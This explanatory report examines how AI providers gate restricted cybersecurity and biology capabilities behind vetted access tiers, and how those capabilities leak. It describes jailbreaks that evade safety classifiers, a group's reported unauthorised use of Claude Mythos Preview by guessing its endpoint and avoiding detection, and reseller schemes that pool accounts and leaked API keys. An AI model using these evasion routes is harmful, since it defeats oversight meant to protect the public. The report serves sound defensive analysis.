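# Access-tier leakage in language models: how restricted capabilities reach users they were not meant for

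## What is an access tier, and when has a capability leaked?

Companies that run large language models now sort their users into access tiers, levels of permission that determine which of a model's capabilities a user or organisation may use. For example, anyone may ask a model to check their own code for mistakes. A bank's security team may also ask for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break into a system, but only after the provider has verified who its members are. Exploit writing is then a restricted capability, because the model can do it but the provider allows it only in some tiers. Access-tier leakage happens when a restricted capability reaches someone outside those tiers, by any route.

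Most restricted capabilities are in cybersecurity and biology, because the same expert help in these fields can serve good or harmful ends (it is "dual-use"). For example, a defender trying to prove that a security flaw is real may send a model the same request as an attacker trying to exploit it.

### How a request reaches a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run and change the model. Providers that want to set access tiers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and take requests from outside. People send requests through an app, and software sends them through an API (application programming interface). Each way of reaching a model is a channel. Other channels include a cloud marketplace, a contractor's system, and another company's product with the model inside it.

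The model usually receives a system prompt before the user's message, in which the provider or a developer sets the model's role and limits. Models mostly follow it, but a determined user can sometimes persuade them to ignore it. So providers also train models to refuse some requests, and add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the ones they rate as harmful. The user may still get an answer from a different model, called a fallback. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the classifiers flagged. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks.

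### From "release or withhold" to tiers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions because it worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the staged release that followed. The smallest version had 124 million parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). OpenAI published a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. In the meantime, four research organisations worked with the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, which was in effect an access tier.

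Staging gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, and it found little. Staging delayed access but did not limit who eventually got the model. OpenAI did not fully control the timing either, because before the last stage, students outside the company had replicated GPT-2 and one group had published a similar model. Stability AI had even less time with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it first offered on its own servers in 2022. According to Solaiman (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later. That paper, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaces the choice between open and closed with six levels of access, from a system that nobody outside the developer can access to one that anyone can download in full.

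*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) uses the case of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to explain the problem with publishing just enough of a model for the good uses. DialoGPT's makers feared offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute for that code online could use the full model, and the rest got no text at all. Knowledge of how to run a system does not divide into harmless and harmful parts. Publication also cannot be undone, and people who receive a file can pass it on.

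Shevlane's alternative, structured access, lets people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model itself. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, since users needed approval and could reach the model only through a web page or an API. The approach, like access tiers in general, depends on two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, while modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering it or building their own copy without the restrictions.

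Access tiers also depend on the provider keeping the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, separate how capable a system may become from who may obtain a capability. They note that once a model is downloaded, its developer can no longer monitor that copy, limit its rate of use, revoke access, update its safeguards, investigate abuse or retire it. They cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable Meta model, for under $200 of computing. A provider cannot maintain a restricted tier on a model that users can retrain for that price.

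By 2026 the best models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that full release would arm attackers, while withholding them would deny defenders a tool they badly needed. In April about 40 organisations were getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI announced that month that it was expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme checks who applicants are and what they do, then loosens safeguards for them. OpenAI explained in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and the level of access.

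### Separate models, or one model with different safeguards

A provider can build tiers in two basic ways. It can train a separate model for the approved group, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses security work less often and can analyse compiled software without its source code. Or it can run one model and vary the safeguards, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model.

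OpenAI combined the two designs in May 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives examples of what each level of access changes. The default GPT-5.5 declined a request for a working demonstration of a published flaw and offered defensive aids such as a version scanner. The same model with looser safeguards, for verified defenders, produced the demonstration but declined to try it on a live target. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separately trained model for a smaller group, carried out that task.

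The two designs are more alike than they look. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The public model therefore already has much of the restricted model's capability, behind refusals and classifiers. A separate model adds real separation only if the public model lacks the restricted skill. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) distinguish a gate, which removes a capability from what a given user's version of the model can compute, from a filter, which withholds the output but leaves the capability intact. They say the safeguards now in use vary between users only outside the weights. With a filter, every public request runs on a system that could do the restricted work, so the restriction holds only if the filter classifies that request correctly.

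### One tier, many channels

A provider has to apply the tier everywhere it sells the model, whichever design it picks. The table compares three kinds of user across four channels. Its bottom row follows the late 2026 terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a trusted access programme with three tiers: Defense Access for everyday defensive work, Red Team Access for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access for tests of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

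| | Provider's app | API | Cloud marketplace | Partner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public user | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, whatever access the product's maker has |
| Developer without approval | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, for the developer and for its customers |
| Verified defender | Defense Access; higher tiers only on Enterprise plans | Approved tier, in assigned workspaces only | Approved tier, on linked accounts only | Defense or Red Team Access, on linked accounts only |

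A tier must be enforced in all twelve cells, because a user the app refuses can open an API account or try a coding tool that runs on the same model. The cell with the weakest safeguards therefore determines how well the tier protects the capability.

Keeping access rules consistent across channels takes work, because what the provider can see and do differs from one channel to another. An October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, is limited to customers with special data arrangements because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. Some months earlier, Anthropic did not offer the programme on Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI at all. OpenAI has also warned that it may have less direct visibility into users who arrive through third-party platforms.

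A grant switches a tier on for a particular organisation, workspace, role or account. The grant is the permission record, so approval alone is not enough to fill a cell correctly either. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator assigns the grant to chosen roles, while on its Team plans the grant covers every user, including colleagues who do no security work.

### What counts as a leak

A capability has leaked when it reaches someone outside the group the provider approved. A colleague on the Team plan is in that group, however little they need the tool. If that colleague lends their password to a friend at another firm, the capability has leaked, even if the friend does nothing harmful with it.

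Restricted capabilities leak by four main routes. In one, the wrong person holds the permission: they borrow or steal an account, pass the vetting under false pretences, or receive access because of an administrator's mistake. Solaiman warned in 2023 that a provider cannot fully monitor whether users share credentials or screens. The April 2026 case of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of this route.

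A capability can also leak when a permitted party passes it on. A security firm might connect its approved account to a product and let customers type their own requests into it. The provider has vetted the right organisation, but the firm then gives the capability to its customers by letting them steer the model. Delivering only a result is different. Under Anthropic's terms, an approved firm may, with separate permission, deliver a finished report that its own staff have reviewed, because those customers never prompt the model or see its raw output.

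An outsider may also get a restricted capability without anyone giving them access. They send a request from an ordinary account, and the safeguard misses it, either because they used a jailbreak or because the classifier did not flag a plainly worded request. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

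Finally, a capability can leak through a model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities, and the first provider's tiers don't apply to the new model. This defeats Shevlane's reproduction controls, whereas the other three routes defeat use controls. Vanagas and colleagues point out that users can also combine their access by pooling their outputs. A person cleared for biology and a person cleared for cybersecurity together have access to both, even though each has stayed within their own tier.

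One incident can involve several routes, as when someone uses a stolen account to collect answers for distillation. Distinguishing the routes still matters because revoking a grant stops the thief but doesn't fix a classifier that misses requests from the public.

Three related problems are not leaks in this sense. A vetted tester who attacks a stranger's server misuses a capability that they were entitled to have. The provider misjudged the person or the purpose, but no capability crossed a tier boundary. Theft of weights, as when Stable Diffusion's weights got out early, gives the thief the whole model, and preventing it depends on server security rather than on accounts and filters. Finally, a provider may decide to open a capability to everyone. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from limiting Mythos-class models to a handful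 of organisations to releasing a public version in less than three months. Anthropic chose to give users of that version general coding ability, but it would be a leak if any of them got the model to do the cyber work that its safeguards were there to block.

### The share of the gap

The definition covers leaks of very different sizes, from a jailbreak that yields a slightly better answer than a search engine to a month of unrestricted use. An illustrative measure, the share of the gap, puts them on one scale. It uses three success rates on the same tasks, with the same time and number of attempts: the outsider's, the restricted tier's, and that of the best tool anyone can get without vetting.

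Share of the gap = (outsider's success − best free tool) ÷ (restricted tier − best free tool)

Suppose the best freely available tool completes 20% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, the restricted tier completes 60%, and an outsider with leaked access completes 24%. The restricted tier is 40 percentage points ahead of the free tool, and the outsider has gained 4 of those points, or 10% of the gap. Dividing 24 by 60 would give 40%, but most of that is ability the outsider could have had from the free tool.

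At 0%, the leak has added nothing to what free tools already offered, and at 100%, the outsider does as well as someone granted access. The share falls when free tools improve, even if the leak does not change. With a free tool at 23%, the same outsider's share falls to about 3%. The share also becomes unstable as the restricted tier's lead shrinks. If the tier completes 22% of tasks and the free tool 20%, an outsider at 21% has closed half the gap with a lead of one percentage point over the free tool. And because the share averages over tasks, a low value can hide one success that matters more than all the failures, such as a working exploit for a system that a hospital depends on.

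## How do AI companies decide who gets which capabilities?

Whether a capability has leaked depends on whom the provider approved, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed whom they approve several times since February 2026. Anthropic began with a short list of organisations and widened it, while OpenAI began with an identity check for individual users and added stricter tiers above it. By late 2026 both companies ran tiered programmes for cybersecurity and smaller ones for biology.

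### From Project Glasswing to Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's restricted tier started as Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used Claude Mythos Preview to test their own defences. Nolan (2026) reported the launch on 7 April in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. The first group had about 50 members, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), and included Google, whose models compete with Claude. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic explained that it wanted defenders to have time to fix their software before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

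On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to its restricted cybersecurity AI program, including some in power, water, healthcare and communications. They came from more than fifteen countries, according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The new partners had to meet Anthropic's security criteria, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. By then, partners had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. That record made a good case for wider access, since the program's roughly 200 partners are a tiny share of the organisations with software worth attacking.

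A week later Anthropic began pairing a public model with a restricted one, as it still does. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) covered the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable went to everyone, with dual-use cyber work blocked, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Nationality then became a criterion alongside trustworthiness. After a suspension that month, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations once the US government had approved. Mythos 5.1, released in September, also went to US organisations first, while Anthropic coordinated with the government on access for others.

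In August Anthropic also gave customers on its Enterprise plans a narrower form of access to Mythos. They can have it scan their own code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. As with the finished reports that approved firms may deliver, customers never prompt the model during the scan, which Anthropic considers much less risky than letting them direct it. This kind of access depends more on the product's limits than on who the customer is.

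The public tier also changed with Fable 5.1, when Anthropic began letting everyone use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, requests for penetration testing (an authorised attempt to break into a system), exploit writing and flaw-hunting in compiled programs still fell back to an Opus model. So a user who got Fable 5 to hunt for flaws in June had obtained a restricted capability that was open to everyone in Fable 5.1 by late September.

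Vetted users can now also apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's cheaper models, one of which has outscored a restricted model on the cybersecurity benchmark CyScenarioBench. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released in September, scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 76.3%. A programme that controlled access to Mythos but left Opus without safeguards would soon have protected very little.

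### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Until 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access and covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then divided it into three tiers, which unlock different kinds of work, and added Mythos to all of them.

Defense Access covers the daily work of a security team, such as responding to a break-in, analysing malware, and checking whether a reported flaw is real and how urgent it is. Both organisations and individuals may apply, and the individuals can include independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software. An individual shows a passport or other government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work and confirm that they meet basic account-security rules.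 Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Red Team Access adds offensive work: penetration testing, imitating known attackers, and developing exploits and attack tools. Only organisations may apply, and they must do more than describe their work. An established testing firm needs one form of outside proof in its own name, which can be a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international forum of incident-response teams), authority to assign entries in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known software flaws), or a recent credit in that list for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report with the confidential parts removed.

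A company that wants its own staff to do such testing needs evidence of a working security programme, such as a current security certificate or a bug bounty scheme (which pays outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. It must name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show the team's skill through certifications, published work or a redacted report. The company reviewing applications aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. Applicants who already qualify for Defense Access can use it while they wait.

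Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems whose failure could hurt many people, such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. Running such a system does not by itself qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to need only Defense Access. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test the systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents them from doing. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government and sets no target date.

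Some activities are banned in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The biology safeguards also still apply to approved users. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees policy violations. Rejected applicants may try again after seven days. This helps honest firms that sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest ones another attempt.

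### OpenAI: from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its programme two months before Glasswing. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February, it proposed to reduce refusals for people who had verified their identity. Individuals could pass an automated check by sending OpenAI a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only group. OpenAI also announced a $10 million fund of credits for defenders.

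In April, when OpenAI added tiers and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, it described a different approach from Glasswing's hand-picked list. It wanted clear, objective criteria, applied increasingly by automated systems, and did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But the most permissive models went to a much smaller group. GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May, to defenders of critical infrastructure. Other verified defenders had the ordinary GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards, which still blocked stealing credentials and deploying malware.

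These arrangements are now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of cybersecurity products. Its Trusted Access scheme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, much like Anthropic's Defense Access, and Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue. Red is open to businesses, although a few individuals have access as an exception.

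Blue users get looser safeguards on only some models. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. It has no effect on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, because those models require Red. On GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models, a Blue user gets reduced refusals only inside an organisation that also has Red approval. An independent researcher with Blue approval can therefore use a more permissive older model or a newer one with the same safeguards as the public. Red organisations are also eligible for GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

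Even approved users normally have to turn on the looser safeguards for a given request. An administrator first enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then turns on a switch that is off by default, while a developer using the API names the tier in the request itself. Some older models keep their earlier behaviour where the switch does not exist. This setting keeps most of a security engineer's routine work under ordinary safeguards, which reduces the number of requests where a mistake could do harm. However, anyone who controls an enabled account can turn it on, so it does not check who is using the account.

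### Programmes for biology

Biologists waited longer than security teams for access to Anthropic's strongest models. In August, Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models because Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. By then, it had enrolled the first participants in what became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The programme gives life-science professionals access to Mythos with safeguards suited to research and development, and leaves the model's other safeguards in place. By November, organisations doing biomedical research could apply, as Anthropic announced when it released version 5.2.

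Restricting research biology limits useful work, such as drug development. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to chosen targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs, and sent the designs to two outside organisations for testing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10 to 15%. The same pre-release tests also covered help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than its predecessor but still below the next risk level in its safety policy, and kept research biology restricted.

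OpenAI also has a more private life-science programme for select institutions that already have a service agreement. They request an application through their account representative. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety controls, security controls and intended use among the factors the company considers. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons. A scientist at a small laboratory without a service agreement has no obvious way to apply.

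### The programmes compared

| Programme | Model | Who may apply | What they must show | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Same models as the public, with looser safeguards (Mythos is Fable underneath) | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; their own description of the work | None stated |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Same | Organisations | Outside proof of skill or standing | None stated |
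| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Same | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems; why the lower tier falls short | US government takes part in every review |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Same (Mythos) | Life-science professionals and organisations | Professional research use | US government helped develop it |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Same models as the public, with fewer refusals on some | Individuals and organisations | Identity or trust information; their own description of the work | Government bodies may apply as users |
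| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Same, plus specialised Cyber models | Organisations, with rare exceptions | Identity or trust information; their capabilities and intended work | Government bodies may apply as users |
| OpenAI: life-science programme | Less restricted version of its services | Select institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls; intended use | None stated |

The two companies differ most in how they describe the evidence applicants need. Anthropic publishes a detailed list for Red Team Access, whereas OpenAI names broad factors, including the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That factor requires judgement, which doesn't fit well with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April. Small firms can use a detailed list to see what they lack, but impostors can also use it to work out what to forge. Anthropic reduces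 that risk by preferring evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. It warns applicants that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

### One applicant's path

Joan Petrie, a fictional tester, looks for software flaws in her spare time and earns part of her living from bug bounties. She applies for Defense Access on a personal Pro plan, submitting her passport and a paragraph about her work. Two days later she can have Claude take apart a malware sample or confirm that a flaw she has found is real. When she asks for a tool to break into a company network, Claude still refuses, because attack tools require Red Team Access, which individuals cannot apply for.

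Petrie then starts a testing firm with a colleague. The firm must apply separately, since her personal approval does not carry over, and it needs an Enterprise or API account. It is four months old and cannot use the small-firm route for another eight months. The partners find and report a flaw in a widely used program, and the CVE list credits the firm. That credit can replace all the requirements on the small-firm list. The partners also confirm that they meet the tier's security requirements, which include background checks on staff. Their review takes longer than two weeks, and the firm has Defense Access in the meantime. It needs a further approval before it may use Claude on work for clients.

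A year later, a power company hires the firm to attack a copy of its grid controls. The firm applies for Specialized Access and submits proof that the power company has authorised the test, along with a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocked. The US government joins the review, and nobody can tell Petrie when it will end.

With OpenAI, she could have started on Daybreak Blue and used GPT-6 Sol with fewer refusals. To get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Sol as well, she would have needed the firm's involvement and Daybreak Red access.

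### What vetting can and cannot show

By the end of this path, Anthropic knows that Petrie is the person in her passport, that her firm exists, and that it has found at least one real flaw. These checks make it harder to invent a security company overnight, and they give Anthropic a real person to pursue if something goes wrong. But they all concern her identity and past. A CVE credit is good evidence of skill, which is just as useful to a criminal.

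Petrie's purpose is harder to establish because defenders and attackers may send the same request, as OpenAI conceded when it launched its programme. Providers therefore rely on applicants' own statements for much of the most important information. Petrie describes her intended work herself. A company with its own testers confirms that it will authorise each test in advance, but it gives this confirmation before most of the tests exist.

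Professional standing is even less useful for deciding access in biology, where the people best able to misuse a model are often trained scientists. In September Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Gounder (2026) noted five cases in *Anthropic report*. Neither account places the scientists in a vetting programme, so these are not known vetting failures, but they do suggest that a check of profession alone would have let such people through. Anthropic could examine the scientists' conversations and still said only that the work *could* support weapons development, and a reviewer with an application form has far less evidence.

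Stricter vetting also turns away more honest people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 applicants are attackers and the rest are defenders. A check that rejects 8 of the attackers and 5% of the defenders admits 2 attackers and turns away about 50 defenders. A stricter check that rejects 9 of the attackers and 20% of the defenders admits 1 attacker and turns away about 200 defenders. Turning away 150 more defenders to stop one more attacker seems excessive if the tier unlocks help with malware analysis, but may be justified if it unlocks help with attacks on a power grid. It therefore makes sense to demand more proof at higher tiers, though neither company has published the error rates needed to judge its thresholds.

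Checks before approval cannot rule out later misuse, so providers keep monitoring customers afterwards. Petrie may fall into debt and sell an exploit, or her firm may hire someone who does. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and for Mythos the default period is 30 days. However, customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal use, which leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if one of them starts misusing the model. OpenAI does not include such an exemption in Daybreak approval, and it warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it cannot see.

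## How do outsiders get in through someone else's account?

An outsider can avoid vetting and get the same access as an approved person by borrowing that person's login or copying a key from their software. The best-known case dates from April 2026.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had started using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Project Glasswing launched. According to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026), they had access before CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency.

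The forum was a Discord chat channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reprints Bloomberg's description of how they got in. One member had tested Anthropic's models for a contractor, and so had permission to use them and the software for evaluating them. To find Mythos, the group guessed its online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. A recent data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps AI companies with training, had exposed that format.

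The group then used Mythos regularly for two weeks. Bloomberg's source said the group asked for harmless things such as simple websites and avoided cybersecurity requests so that Anthropic would not notice them. They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that they reportedly still had access when the story came out.

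Anthropic has confirmed little of this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. A small number of outside vendors help Anthropic develop models, according to AFP's report in Daily Sabah, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The vendor's environment was separate from the systems that paying customers use, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*. Bloomberg withheld the contractor's name for security reasons, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

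The rest depends on one unnamed person, who feared reprisal, and on the documents, screenshots and live demonstration of the model that this person provided. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos by 21 April, but it cannot show when the access began or whether the group really stayed away from hacking. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) and SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the story within a day, but both relied on Bloomberg, so they do not confirm it independently.

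Later accounts differ on how the group got in. Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, quotes a security executive, Shane Fry, who had heard that the users simply changed a model name. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a worker who broke into a protected environment and then let colleagues in. Bloomberg's account leaves open whether the worker's permission covered Mythos. If it did, a trusted person shared their legitimate access. If it did not, Anthropic or its vendor failed to check which models that person could use.

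Some commentators drew much larger conclusions. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He may be right about the numbers, but the outsiders reportedly got in through a contractor that evaluated models, and Bloomberg's source did not blame any partner's staff. Lindner also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) made the same argument about several foreign intelligence agencies. A state could certainly recruit a contractor too, which is a reason to worry about this route but not evidence that a state used it.

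### The suspected China-linked access

In June, a report on the news site Semafor gave Lindner's suspicion some support. On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to limit Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The source was one unnamed person. Albergotti could not establish which organisation was involved, how it got in, or how the White House found out.

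Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when the two sides discussed the order, and that the company bans use of its products from within China. The reply casts doubt on whether the suspicion mattered much to the order, but it does not rule out such access, and people in China regularly get around the ban.

Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, retold Semafor's story but said the group had used a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5. Albergotti's report also covers that jailbreak but does not connect it to the suspected group. The difference matters because better account security would help only if the group reached Mythos itself, not if it jailbroke Fable from an ordinary account. Neither report offers evidence that would settle which happened, or whether either did.

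### The trade in accounts and keys

Most people who use someone else's account want a lower price or a way around a regional ban. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes the resellers that serve them through what are known in Chinese as transfer stations. A transfer station is a server outside China that takes a customer's request, forwards it to Anthropic from an account the reseller controls, and sends back the answer. Customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, sometimes as little as a tenth of Anthropic's price.

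Resellers can charge so little because they pay little for the accounts. According to Qian, they register accounts in bulk to collect a $5 free credit, buy other people's unused allowances, exploit education discounts, and split a $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, although Qian could not verify how many. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, reports that resellers also use badly protected customer-support chatbots. These chatbots pass a stranger's request to the model, and the company that runs the chatbot pays the bill.

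Resellers also pool API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the account. It works like a password, so anyone who copies it can use the account. Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident, for example by uploading code that contains one. Resellers spread requests across many keys using free, open-source software that honest companies also use.

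People who buy access through an unofficial API service may not get the model they paid for. Qian cites a test from *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on medical questions, compared with about 84% through the official API. The study also warns that a service that passes a check once may later supply a different model. Scientists use these services too, and the study found 17 whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers. Resellers may also sell records of their customers' conversations, which other developers could use for distillation, but Qian found no proof of how common this is.

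Identity checks have not ended the trade. Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Qian reports, based on informal conversations and desk research, that agents now recruit people in lower-income countries to pass such checks in person. When Anthropic closes one account, a reseller can replace it within hours, because separate businesses supply the phone numbers, payment cards and verified identities.

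Most of this trade does not leak restricted capabilities. Chinese social media filled with first impressions of Fable 5 soon after its release, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Those users had got around a regional ban, but Fable's cyber safeguards still applied to them. The trade would threaten access tiers if a reseller added a vetted account to its pool. Dozens of strangers could then send requests under one approved name, and Anthropic would see the reseller's network address instead of theirs.

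Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Anthropic had given testers an unannounced model with the identifier claude-oceanus-v1-p on 3 June, and that within hours someone had allegedly resold access to it through a Chinese proxy for $16 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). The identifier led to speculation that the model was a successor to Mythos Preview. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* traced the name to social posts and third-party reports, and noted that Anthropic had neither announced such a model nor confirmed a compromised channel.

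The claim appears to have no better source than a reseller's listing. That is weak evidence, because sellers in this market substitute one model for another and can charge more for a secret model, which gives them a strong reason to invent one. The alleged route is still plausible, since a tester with a working key could sell access to the model without giving the buyer the key.

### Which controls stop which failures

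Anthropic and OpenAI both require stronger account security from vetted users than from the public, starting with the login. In phishing, an attacker sends someone to a fake login page and collects whatever they type. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but the attacker can collect that code on the fake page too and use it immediately. A passkey is a secret that the user's device uses to sign a message from the website. It works only on the site where the user registered it, so a fake page can't collect anything the attacker could use.

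Anthropic requires MFA for Defense Access but accepts any form of it, while its two higher tiers require a phishing-resistant form. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require the phishing-resistant form. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or physical keys. It also turns off account recovery by email and text message, since an attacker may control the victim's inbox or phone number. The setting shortens login sessions and alerts users to new logins. OpenAI required it from 1 June for individuals who use its most permissive cyber models, while organisations may instead confirm that their own login system resists phishing.

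Some passkeys synchronise between devices, so a thief who takes over the account that stores them may get a copy. A hardware key is a small physical device that stores a passkey and does not let anyone copy it. OpenAI planned to require one from 1 September, according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, an announcement by Yubico, which makes such keys. OpenAI later gave 1 October as the deadline for existing individual users. The requirement also makes casual sharing harder, because a member who wants to lend an account must hand over the device or log in for the borrower. However, honest users who carelessly lose all their keys and recovery codes may lose their accounts for good.

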